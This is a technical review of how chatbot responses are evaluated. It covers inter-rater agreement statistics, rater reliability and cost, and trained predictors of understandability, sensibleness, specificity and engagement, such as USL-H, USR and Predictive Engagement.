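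For the weak chatbot, each rater says yes to 55 of the 100 responses. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 30.25% of the responses (0.55 × 0.55) and no to 20.25% (0.45 × 0.45). They would agree 50.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.80. For the better chatbot, each rater says yes to 93 responses. They would agree 87% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or 0.23.

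### Restricted range

The raters in this example disagree on ten responses in each set, yet kappa is more than three times as high for the weak chatbot. The cause is restricted range. When nearly all the items deserve the same score, a few disagreements outweigh the little real variation between them. Correlations have the same problem. For yes-or-no answers, the Pearson correlation equals kappa if both raters say yes equally often.

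For USR's question on understandability, the correlation between raters was 0.51 on Topical-Chat, where the models' responses were often garbled, and 0.30 on PersonaChat, where nearly all responses were clear. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the lower correlation to PersonaChat's simple language. The few confusing responses required background knowledge, such as that "cod" can mean the video game *Call of Duty*, and raters differed in which pieces they lacked.

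Raw agreement on whether responses were understandable was probably higher for PersonaChat than for Topical-Chat. Raters found about 68% of the Topical-Chat responses and 96% of the PersonaChat responses understandable, including the human-written ones. If all raters said yes equally often, these percentages and the correlations imply that two raters gave the same answer about 79% of the time on Topical-Chat and 95% on PersonaChat.

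A low agreement figure doesn't always mean that the question was unclear. Adding garbled responses to the sample, for example, would raise the correlation between raters even if their judgment didn't improve. Researchers should therefore publish how often raters gave each answer alongside the agreement figure.

### Agreement on each dimension

The table below gives the published agreement between raters for the three schemes in which people rated single responses on graded or yes-or-no questions. For USL-H, Phy and colleagues had four volunteers rate 250 responses, five to each of 50 conversations.

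| Dimension | USR, Topical-Chat | USR, PersonaChat | FED | USL-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Natural (USR) or fluent (FED) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.71 | |
| Maintains context (USR), relevant (FED) or sensible (USL-H) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Specific | | | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Interesting | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.82 | |
| Engaging | | | 0.80 | |
| Correct, meaning no misunderstanding | | | 0.78 | |
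| Semantically appropriate | | | 0.68 | |
| Uses knowledge | 0.71 | 0.81 | | |
| Overall quality | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| *Measure* | *Average correlation between pairs of raters* | *Average correlation between pairs of raters* | *Correlation of each rating with a mean* | *Cohen's kappa* |

For FED's questions about whole conversations, agreement was between 0.77 and 0.84, except for consistency at 0.56.

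FED's higher figures don't show that its crowd workers agreed more than USR's researchers, because the columns measure different things. The choice of measure also matters in the USL-H ratings, where overall quality had the lowest kappa of the four questions, at 0.41, but the highest average correlation between raters, at 0.71. Phy and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lack of detailed instructions for that question, but it probably comes mostly from the longer scale. The overall question had four possible answers, and kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 3, while correlation counts close scores as partial agreement.

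FED's figures are high partly because of how Mehri and Eskenazi processed the ratings. They removed the rating furthest from the mean if its distance was more than half the standard deviation of the five ratings. The furthest of five ratings always meets that condition unless all five are identical, so the rule as written deletes a rating from every question on which the workers disagreed. If four workers answer "yes" and one answers "somewhat", the rule deletes the "somewhat" and the item counts as unanimous.

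They then correlated each remaining rating with a mean, which is less noisy than another single rating and so gives a higher correlation. The mean includes the rating itself according to the main text, but only the other ratings according to a table caption. Including the rating itself raises the correlation considerably. With a mean of four ratings, even people who answered at random would score 0.5, because each rating is part of the mean it is compared with.

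If every pair of raters agrees equally well, these figures can be roughly converted into correlations between two raters. FED's 0.82 for overall quality becomes about 0.56 if the mean includes the rating itself and 0.75 if it doesn't. USR's 0.72 on Topical-Chat lies between those two values. FED's 0.52 for understandability becomes less than 0.1 or about 0.4, respectively. Mehri and Eskenazi describe agreement as high on all of FED's dimensions, but agreement on understandability is too low for that description in either case. They suggest that understandability and consistency scored lower because raters couldn't answer "somewhat". For understandability, restricted range is at least as likely an explanation, since raters could understand nearly all the responses.

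Comparisons within a column are safer. In USR, raters agreed most about whether a response used the given fact, apart from a near tie with overall quality on Topical-Chat. This makes sense because they could check the response against the fact. In FED, raters agreed more about interest than about relevance, although interest might seem the most subjective dimension. The instructions and the mix of responses seem to affect agreement as much as the dimension itself.

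ABC-Eval's alphas come from the 100 conversations that two people labelled. Most behaviour labels had higher agreement than the graded ratings, but the estimates for antisocial and unintelligible responses are very uncertain because raters found so few of them.

### How many raters are enough

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) examines how much extra raters help. Crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated them on 18 dimensions. Each worker received ten conversations, including one deliberately bad control. Removing seven workers who failed this or other checks left 1,053 ratings from 117 people, or about five per conversation.

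They estimated the reliability of each dimension, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations and not from strict raters, lenient raters or noise. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Dimension | One rater | About five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
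| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Understanding | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

By the same formula, it would take about 16 raters to measure humanness as reliably as five measure accuracy. Müller and colleagues conclude that outsiders struggle to judge social qualities. That may be true, but the range is restricted here too. Both speakers in these conversations were human, so there can't have been much real variation in humanness. It might be easier to rate in a set that included some clumsy chatbots.

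Müller and colleagues also found a strong halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences their ratings of the separate dimensions. Average scores for satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy rose and fell together. Correlations alone can't prove a halo effect, because a good recommendation might really increase all four, but the workers' speed makes one plausible. They took a median of about 23 minutes to rate ten conversations, which is less than eight seconds per question, including reading time. Someone working that fast would be tempted to form one opinion of a conversation and use it to answer all 18 questions.

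ABC-Eval's separate tasks should reduce this risk. A rater looking only for contradictions doesn't need to judge the conversation as a whole, and another rater can look for failures of empathy.

### What the extra time buys

The more detailed methods cost much more. Finch and colleagues timed each method on the same conversations, which had about 15 chatbot turns each. The dollar figures below assume pay of $20 an hour.

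| Method | Median minutes | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the whole conversation on eight dimensions | 2.8 | $0.94 | A quick overall score, with dimensions that overlap heavily |
| Compare two conversations on eight dimensions | 4.4 per pair | $1.45 per pair | A preference between two systems |
| Label behaviours, using the recommended set | 15.2 | $5.06 | The type, place and frequency of each fault |
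| Rate every turn on eight dimensions | 19.9 | $6.65 | The place where quality drops, with dimensions that overlap less |
| Label all 16 behaviours | 25.6 | $8.53 | As for the recommended set, plus some less useful labels |

Behaviour labels seem the better choice for a team that wants to know what to fix. They are easier to interpret than ratings of every turn and take about a quarter less time.

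Behaviour labels are an inefficient choice for a team that only wants to know which system people prefer. In the time one person needs to label a conversation, five people could rate it as a whole. Müller and colleagues' results suggest that five raters would make an overall score much more reliable. These times also exclude writing practice conversations and training raters, which takes much more work for behaviour labels than for eight simple questions.

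### Users or outside readers

Most of these ratings come from readers who took no part in the conversation. They are easy to recruit, and several of them can rate the same text. But they have to guess how the user felt, and recent studies suggest that they often disagree.

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, showed crowd workers 175 pairs of conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. Two workers judged each pair, choosing the system that the user would find more satisfying or answering "about the same". They gave the same answer only 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189, which together imply that chance alone would produce about 35% agreement. When neither worker called a tie, they agreed 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Language models played the users, so there was no real person's satisfaction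 to show which workers were right. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the conversations in a pair were nearly equal in quality.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers chat with a language model and rate the conversation straight afterwards. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outside readers then answered the same questions as if they were the user. Agreement among the outside readers was low, with alpha below 0.25 on every question. In one conversation, a user who was excited about moving out west gave the chatbot 1 out of 5 for preference, while the outside readers' average was 3.67. Both scored its empathy at 4. The outside readers may have missed a problem with the chatbot's way of talking, since the user gave it 1 for similarity to their own style, while the outside readers again averaged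 3.67.

Users' preferences correlated strongly with their own ratings of stylistic similarity (0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in factual ones), but only weakly with outsiders' ratings of it. A halo effect could explain some of the strong correlation, since the same person gave both scores at the same time.

Outsiders also misread emotions. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares the emotions people reported after customer-service conversations with the labels outside annotators chose. Agreement was low, with an average alpha of 0.21, and the annotators sometimes read annoyance as a neutral mood. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) cites four earlier studies with similar mismatches and uses people's own reports to study dissatisfaction.

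The alternative is to ask users, but they rarely answer in everyday use. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users pressed the dislike button only 65 times in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. They were far more likely to repeat their question (10,337 cases) or rephrase it (4,773). These signs are ambiguous, since people may rephrase a question because they have thought of a better one. None of them identifies a dimension either. A dislike, for example, could mean that the response was false, dull or too long.

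The best rater depends on the dimension. Only users know whether they enjoyed a conversation or felt understood, so they should rate satisfaction and engagement where possible. Outside readers can judge whether a response is intelligible or contradicts an earlier one, because the evidence is in the text. Factual correctness should be rated by someone who knows the subject or can look it up, since a user who doesn't know the subject may be satisfied with wrong advice.

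A study can also use both groups. In the ABC-Eval study, undergraduates chatted with the bots and rated each conversation when it ended, and professional annotators labelled the behaviours later. Finch and colleagues used the undergraduates' quality ratings to test which behaviours went with good conversations, so no annotator's general impression could affect both the behaviour labels and the quality ratings.

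## Predicting understandability, sensibleness and specificity

Collecting human ratings for every new version of a chatbot is slow and expensive. Researchers found they could train small predictors of understandability, sensibleness and specificity without any ratings. They use replies from real conversations as good examples and create bad ones by damaging or swapping those replies. They use human ratings only to test the trained predictors.

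### Valid-utterance prediction

Phy and colleagues built USL-H using DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. They trained chatbots on one half to supply test responses, and trained three predictors on the other half. All three predictors start from BERT, a language model already trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text.

For understandability, a program takes an utterance, decides at random whether it will become a valid or an invalid example, and changes it accordingly. Reply A from the egg example could turn into any of these:

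| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | valid |
| Remove final punctuation | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water | valid |
| Remove common function words | ten minutes, cool cold water. | valid |
| Shuffle the words | cold ten it minutes in about water cool then | invalid |
| Drop random words | About minutes, cool in water | invalid |
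| Repeat a random span | About ten minutes ten minutes, then cool it in cold water | invalid |

The harmless changes reflect how people often leave out punctuation and small words in conversation. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in the utterance. The predictor combines these lists into one for the whole utterance by keeping the largest number at each position. A final layer converts the combined list into the probability that the utterance is valid, and that probability is the submetric.

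The predictor's main weakness is that it learns only the kinds of damage in its training data. In USR's rating instructions, Mehri and Eskenazi include an unintelligible response about the film *Inception* that contains the words "it 's also the first racing movie to be a woman". That clause has normal word order and no missing or repeated words, so a valid-utterance predictor could easily classify it as valid. The training labels can also contradict each other. If the random deletion removes only function words, the program labels the result invalid even though it is almost identical to a valid example.

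### Next-utterance prediction

A predictor of sensibleness needs the context as well as the reply. Phy and colleagues used pairs of consecutive utterances from DailyDialog as valid examples, and made invalid ones by replacing the second utterance with a random one from the training data. For example, the egg question followed by reply A would be valid, but the same question followed by "My sister plays the cello" would be invalid. BERT processes both utterances as a single sequence, and the predictor outputs the probability that the pair is valid.

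A little probability theory shows what this predictor ends up measuring. If real and random pairs are equally common in training, the best possible output is

P(real) = p(reply | context) / (p(reply | context) + p(reply)),

where p(reply | context) is how often the reply follows this context and p(reply) is how often it occurs anywhere. Suppose "It depends" makes up one in 1,000 replies, both to egg questions and in general. Its score is then 0.5. If reply A makes up one in 1,000 replies to egg questions but only one in a million overall, its score is 0.999. The remark about the cello is rarer after an egg question than elsewhere, so it scores below 0.5. The predictor therefore measures how closely a reply is tied to its context, which is a mixture of sensibleness and specificity. Most people would call "It depends" sensible, but it gets a middling score.

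Random replies are also too easy to reject. Few of them are about eggs, so a model can do well in training just by checking whether the two utterances share a topic. Such a model would probably accept "An egg has about six grams of protein" as an answer to the question. It might accept scrambled reply E too, because the real and random pairs both consist of ordinary sentences and training includes no scrambled ones. Some random replies also happen to be good answers but are labelled as wrong, such as "About ten minutes", taken from a conversation about a bus and paired with the egg question.

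Training on harder wrong answers doesn't automatically solve this. BERT-RUBER, an older predictor, uses random replies as wrong answers, while its variant EN-PONE uses replies that a search model has picked as relevant. On the USL-H test data, the Pearson correlation with human ratings of sensibleness was 0.52 for BERT-RUBER and 0.49 for EN-PONE. Phy and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of the method behind EN-PONE, so this may not be a fair test of using harder wrong answers. Their own predictor reached 0.63 with random replies. They suggest it did better because BERT processes the context and the reply together, while the other two predictors encode them separately.

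### Masked-word likelihood

Phy and colleagues assumed that a reply is specific if it contains at least one uncommon word. They hide one word of the reply at a time, and BERT estimates the probability of the hidden word from the rest of the reply, without using the context. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so unexpected words raise it.

If the model gives the two words of "It depends" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the score is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.2, or 2.3. If the five words of "My sister plays the cello" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.01, the score is 11.1, of which "cello" contributes 4.6.

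Part of the difference comes from length, since every extra word adds to the total. The per-word scores, 1.2 and 2.2, are much closer together. In the USL-H data, the total had a Pearson correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of specificity, but a per-word version reached only 0.28 (after reversing its sign). Length therefore probably explains some of the total's correlation. This is reasonable up to a point, because a longer reply has more room for detail, but padding would also raise the score. So would nonsense such as reply E, in which almost every word is unexpected. USL-H limits the problem with nonsense when it combines the scores, by counting specificity only as far as the reply is sensible.

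### USR's two models

USR measures the likelihood of a response in nearly the same way as USL-H, but counts a likely response as understandable and natural, whereas USL-H counts an unlikely one as specific. Mehri and Eskenazi started from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and trained it further on the conversations in Topical-Chat or PersonaChat. The model estimates the probability of each hidden word in the response, given the conversation history.

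Likelihood is a poor measure of understandability when a response repeats itself. Phy and colleagues found that it gave high scores to rambling responses, such as one that kept returning to "a good place to get a new place". When one "place" is hidden, the others are still visible, so the missing word is easy to guess. Their valid-utterance predictor correctly gave such responses low scores because it had been trained on examples with repeated words.

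USR's second model is a retrieval classifier. Mehri and Eskenazi trained the same RoBERTa model to distinguish real responses from random ones, much as in next-utterance prediction. One version takes the conversation history and the fact that the response is supposed to use as context, and the other takes only the fact. They proposed the classifier as a measure of whether a response maintains context, uses knowledge and is interesting. They argued that it can measure interest because generic responses appear among both the real and the random examples, so the classifier often scores them at about 0.5.

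Like the others, the version given only the fact does not check whether a reply is true. If the fact were "A large egg needs about ten minutes to hard-boil", reply B would probably get credit for using it, even though B's figure of forty minutes contradicts it.

### The egg replies again

The table gives the scores one would expect from each training method. They are not measured results.

| Reply | Valid utterance | Next utterance, or USR's classifier with the history | Unusual words (USL-H) | Likely words in context (USR) |
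|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" | high | high | medium | high |
| B "About forty minutes at a full boil" | high | high | medium | high |
| C "It depends" | high | medium | low | high |
| D "My sister plays the cello" | high | low | high | lower, because "cello" is unexpected |
| E "Minutes egg the ten boil about" | low | possibly high | high | low |

Together, the predictors can identify what is wrong with C, D and E. None distinguishes A from B, because a false number is as fluent and relevant as a true one.

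### Results for USL-H

Phy and colleagues tested their predictors on the 250 responses their volunteers had rated. For each context, two of the five responses came from search systems, two from text-generating models and one from a person.

| Dimension | Predictor | Pearson | Spearman | Average correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Valid utterance | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
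| Sensibleness | Next utterance | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | Masked-word likelihood | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The comparison with people may overstate how well the predictor judged sensibleness, where its result looks as good as a person's. If Phy and colleagues compared its scores with the average of their four volunteers' ratings, as is usual, its target was less noisy than one person's ratings. A fifth volunteer who agreed with the four as well as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of about 0.73 with that average. The predictor also trained on the same collection of conversations that supplied the test contexts, which gave it an advantage. Still, its correlation of 0.63 was strong for a model that had learned from no ratings.

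Understandability was much harder to predict, although detecting garbled text sounds like the easiest of the three tasks. The gap between its Pearson and Spearman correlations suggests that the predictor identified some badly garbled responses, which strongly affect Pearson correlation, but ranked the rest almost randomly. This may be because most of the rest were equally understandable.

### Results for USR

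Mehri and Eskenazi published the correlation of every submodel with every dimension. These are the Spearman correlations, for 300 responses on Topical-Chat and 240 on PersonaChat:

| Human rating | Likelihood, Topical-Chat | Likelihood, PersonaChat | Classifier with history and fact, Topical-Chat | Classifier with history and fact, PersonaChat | Classifier with fact only, Topical-Chat | Classifier with fact only, PersonaChat |
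|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Natural | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Maintains context | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Interesting | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Uses knowledge | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.45 | −0.09 |

The likelihood score's correlation with understandability was 0.33 on Topical-Chat but only 0.12 on PersonaChat, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 240 responses. Much of the difference arises because people could understand nearly all the PersonaChat responses, so the ratings varied little.

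The first column of figures is a bigger problem for separate submetrics, because on Topical-Chat likelihood predicted understandability, naturalness, context and interest almost equally well. This suggests that it was measuring something those ratings have in common. Many of the responses were garbled, and a garbled response usually gets low ratings for everything. A developer who saw a low likelihood score would know that something was wrong with the response, but not which quality was poor.

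The retrieval classifier predicted some qualities much better than others. On PersonaChat, the version with the history had a correlation of 0.56 with maintaining context, compared with 0.26 for METEOR, the word-overlap metric, but only 0.14 with understandability. The version that read only the fact was useful on Topical-Chat but not on PersonaChat, where its highest correlation with any dimension was 0.06.

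### Borrowing classifiers from other tasks

In *Proxy Indicators for the Quality of Open-domain Dialogues*, Nedelchev, Lehmann and Usbeck (2021) tested whether models with no dialogue training could stand in for dialogue submetrics. They ran seven versions of BERT on USR's data, each already trained on a task from GLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers use to compare models.

The closest match for understandability was a classifier trained to recognise grammatical sentences. It reached a Spearman correlation of 0.23 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.33 for USR's likelihood score. On PersonaChat, the best single classifier reached 0.12, but it measured how similar in meaning the response was to the context, which has little to do with understandability.

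The similarity classifier was also the best of the seven at predicting whether a response maintained context, with correlations of 0.23 on Topical-Chat and 0.35 on PersonaChat. But similarity is an odd standard for a reply, because the reply most similar to "How long should I boil an egg?" is the same question. It makes more sense as a measure of whether a response uses a given fact, since the response is expected to repeat that fact. When responses were compared with the fact instead of the context, the same classifier had correlations of 0.45 on Topical-Chat and 0.72 on PersonaChat, higher than USR's best result of 0.63.

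A classifier trained to recognise whether a sentence answers a question did not predict sensibleness on Topical-Chat. Its correlation with maintaining context was almost exactly zero, perhaps because most remarks in a chat are not questions. Nedelchev and colleagues also combined all seven classifiers by regression and reached a correlation of 0.34 with understandability on Topical-Chat. That matches USR's likelihood score, but the regression needed people's overall ratings to learn its weights, while the classifiers alone need no ratings.

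### Seven languages

Artificial examples are cheap only if there are conversations to make them from, and most public dialogue data is in English. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2023), in *Towards Multilingual Automatic Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, tested whether machine translation could fill the gap. They translated DailyDialog into Portuguese, German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, and trained valid-utterance and next-utterance predictors on XLM-RoBERTa, a model that covers 100 languages. (They call the two methods valid sentence prediction and next sentence prediction.)

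For the test, they had the 250 USL-H responses translated into Japanese and asked editors to correct the translations while keeping the original faults, such as a sentence that repeats itself. They reused the ratings of the English responses instead of having the translations rated, so the test assumes that each response is equally understandable in both languages.

The table gives correlations averaged over the seven languages. Mendonça and colleagues used a model to rank the translations by estimated quality so that they could train on only the best ones.

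| Training data | Understandability, Pearson | Understandability, Spearman | Sensibleness, Pearson | Sensibleness, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| English and the best 5% of translations | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| English and the best 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| English and all translations | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

A sensibleness predictor trained only on English transferred to other languages with almost no loss. It did nearly as well as any other, and the amount of translated data made little difference. By contrast, adding all the translations cut the understandability predictor's average Pearson correlation by nearly half, and in French the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.01.

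A bad translation can scramble a training sentence that the program then labels as valid, so the understandability predictor learns to accept scrambled text. In next-utterance prediction, the real and random replies both contain translation errors, so the errors don't help distinguish between them. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that the words linking a reply to its context usually survive translation, and that a reply with errors can therefore still score highly.

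This robustness also suggests that the sensibleness predictor is shallow. If it can ignore broken grammar, it is probably relying on topical keywords. The choice of random replies may have encouraged this, because Mendonça and colleagues discarded any that were too similar to the real ones, which avoids labelling good replies as bad but makes the rest even easier to reject.

The gains from filtering are less certain than the damage from bad translations. Mendonça and colleagues chose 5% and 75% as the best shares using the same 250 responses on which they measured the gains, so some of the improvement could be luck. ChatGPT, prompted for a score from 1 to 5, did about as well on average as the best small predictors, but had a higher Spearman correlation on understandability (0.26).

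### Whether these dimensions still separate models

These predictors were trained to recognise faults that were common in 2020, and current models make far fewer of them. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, had three members of their laboratory read 100 short dialogues written by GPT-3.5. None found a problem with fluency, so a predictor that always answered "fluent" would have been right every time, and no correlation with their judgements could be calculated. The readers did find contradictions and lapses of common sense. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *Soda-Eval*, likewise describe dialogues from the same collection as generally fluent and relevant, with recurring faults in coherence and common sense.

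The best recent evidence on sensibleness comes from Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They hired professional scriptwriters to write conversations on subjects such as travel planning and customer service. At each turn, models including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 wrote their own continuation, and five people judged whether it was reasonable. As a check, they also included random replies, which scored lowest, and human replies reworded by GPT-4o, which scored highest. Next-utterance predictors train on much the same contrast, between real and random replies, so success at that task doesn't show that they can tell current models apart.

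In a pilot, Subasic and colleagues also asked people which of two continuations was more reasonable. People could not consistently rank one reasonable continuation above another, so the final study used a yes-or-no question. This limits what any predictor can achieve, because there may be no stable human ranking of two replies that both make sense.

Even a model that usually makes sense can fail often enough for users to notice. If 90% of a model's replies were reasonable and the failures were independent, nearly half of all conversations with six replies would contain at least one unreasonable reply. In one published example, a user is shopping for a car, the assistant asks what size, and the next turn begins "Trucks are great for hauling and towing", although nobody has mentioned a truck. The annotator marked this turn as unreasonable, but a predictor that relied on topical overlap would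 probably accept it because cars and trucks are related topics.

Understandability can still distinguish between smaller models in languages other than English. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had eight open-weight chatbots hold about 36,000 conversations in six languages with a language model playing the user, then used GPT-4.1 to label the faults. Qwen2.5 models did poorly in German, particularly on understandability, and a quick check found Chinese or English words in many of their responses. The chatbots date from 2024, so newer ones may mix languages less often. Mendonça and colleagues also think GPT-4.1 probably overestimates the number of faults.

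Evidence about specificity is more limited because neither the scriptwriters' conversations nor *MEDAL* included ratings of it. Long, detailed answers are now common, so a score that rises with length and unusual words is probably little help in judging which of two modern assistants is better.

### Where small predictors are still useful

Small predictors can still contribute to a larger system. In 2023, the eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge included a contest to predict human ratings of responses in English, Chinese and Spanish. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, report that the winning team combined valid-utterance, next-utterance and masked-word predictors with an engagement predictor and scores from ChatGPT. Its scores for single responses had an average Spearman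 correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, compared with 0.37 for the runner-up. The ranking counts only each team's best entry, so it doesn't show how much the small predictors added to ChatGPT's scores.

Another team in the contest used a language model to score grammatical correctness, but the model gave every response the same score, so the team submitted random numbers instead. The constant score may have been close to right, since about four fifths of the English test responses for that task came from conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3, which rarely make grammatical mistakes.

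The strongest argument for small predictors today is that they need little computing power. Nedelchev and colleagues ran their classifiers on a laptop in about half an hour. A team with millions of logged replies could use a valid-utterance predictor to find the few garbled ones and send only those to a person or a larger model. Some faults don't need a trained predictor. When Mendonça and colleagues chose conversations for people to rate in *MEDAL*, they left out those in which the chatbot had switched to another language, because simple rules can detect that.

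## Predicting engagement and interest

A response can be clear, sensible and specific and still bore the user. Interest also seems important to people's overall judgement. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), interest correlated more closely with overall quality than any other dimension did (0.66, against 0.57 for maintaining context and 0.50 for naturalness). Predicting engagement is difficult partly because researchers use the word for three kinds of evidence, which don't always agree.

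### Behaviour, readers' ratings and users' reports

| Evidence | Typical measures | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's behaviour | Turns, minutes, days of use | Whether people keep talking or come back | People also keep talking when the system has failed them |
| A reader's rating | "Is the response engaging?" | Which response was dull | The reader isn't the person having the conversation |
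| The user's own report | Stars or a satisfaction score | Whether this person liked it | Few users answer, and their standards differ |

If a user asks how to boil an egg and the assistant misunderstands three times, the user has to write three extra messages. If engagement is measured by the number of turns, this conversation scores higher than one in which the assistant answers at once.

Short conversations are ambiguous too. In *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users in 1,000 conversations with each of seven assistants. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most conversations that the simulated users left satisfied (152) and the most that they abandoned (47). A count of early departures alone would not distinguish between the two.

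Long use can even be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training a chatbot to prolong conversations might also teach it to express romantic interest.

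Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the responses. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which messages, conversations and days of use all declined, whichever version of the chatbot people had. Without a comparison group, the developers could have mistaken fading novelty for worsening responses. A few researchers define engagement more broadly. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), engagement in persuasive conversations means the amount of money the user agrees to donate.

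### Turns and minutes in the Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize was unusually well suited to studying behaviour because members of the public had over a million conversations with its bots. Venkatesh and colleagues measured each bot's engagement by the median length of its conversations, in turns and in time, and by ratings from "Engagement Evaluators". Amazon recruited these evaluators, more than 2,000 Alexa users, to rate their own conversations for engagement, and they rated over 10,000 conversations. Ordinary users instead answered the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with one to five stars.

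The table shows how closely several measures correlated with the ratings. Frequent users are those who had talked to the same bot at least twice.

| Measure | All users | Frequent users | Engagement Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement Evaluators' ratings | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Median duration | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Average run of turns on one topic | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Share of responses that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.82 |

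Duration correlated strongly with the ratings, but the error rate correlated more strongly. People probably talk longer with bots that make sense, so a developer who already measures the error rate may learn little more from duration.

Asking specifically about engagement lowered the scores without changing the ranking much. The evaluators gave an average of 2.4 and ordinary users 3.0. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that people may be harsher when they are looking for engagement.

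These correlations use medians for groups of conversations, so they don't show how well duration predicts one person's opinion. To test that, the team trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the user's rating from the words, the duration, the number of turns and the bot's response time. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with the ratings, which is enough to pick the higher-rated of two conversations about 61% of the time. Duration and number of turns therefore predicted individual ratings only weakly, even when combined with the words and response time.

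Venkatesh and colleagues knew that misunderstandings can make conversations longer. They looked at a random sample and concluded that the effect was negligible, though they published no figures. Their conclusion is plausible for social chat, because a frustrated user can leave. Duration would be a much worse measure of engagement in customer service, where someone who needs a refund has to stay.

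### Predictive Engagement

The number of turns in a conversation is known only when it ends, and it doesn't show which response made the user lose interest. In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) tried to predict engagement for each response instead. No public dataset had engagement labels for single responses, so they used labels from whole conversations.

The engagement data came from ConvAI, a chatbot competition in which people rated whole conversations for engagement from 0 to 5. To test whether these scores were related to how engaging the individual responses were, Mechanical Turk workers rated 297 responses from 50 of the conversations. Five workers rated each response, seeing only the response and the message before it, and they agreed fairly well (kappa was 0.52). The average rating of a conversation's responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.85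 with the conversation's overall score. The correlation was 0.72 when using only the highest-rated response and 0.49 when using only the lowest-rated one.

Ghazarian and colleagues then gave every response the score of the conversation it came from, so a "Hello" in a conversation that scored 5 also got a 5. These copied scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the workers' ratings of the same responses. Half of the 50 conversations were between two people and half involved a bot, so part of this correlation may only reflect that people were more engaging than bots. Copied scores can't distinguish good responses from bad ones within a single conversation.

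They counted scores up to 2 as "not engaging" and higher scores as "engaging". This gave 13,124 labelled responses, 79% of them not engaging. Like USL-H's predictors, the classifier starts from BERT's list of numbers for each word. It combines these into one list for the message and one for the response, by averaging them or keeping the largest number at each position. It then joins the two lists and feeds them to a small neural network with three hidden layers, which outputs the probability that the response is engaging.

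After training on ConvAI, the classifier had a second round of training on 300 pairs from DailyDialog that workers had labelled directly.

For the test, Ghazarian and colleagues took the average of the engagement score and the relevance score from BERT-RUBER, and compared it with people's ratings of overall quality. These are the Spearman correlations for the version that averages the word lists:

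| Responses | Relevance alone | Engagement alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from a text-generating model | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
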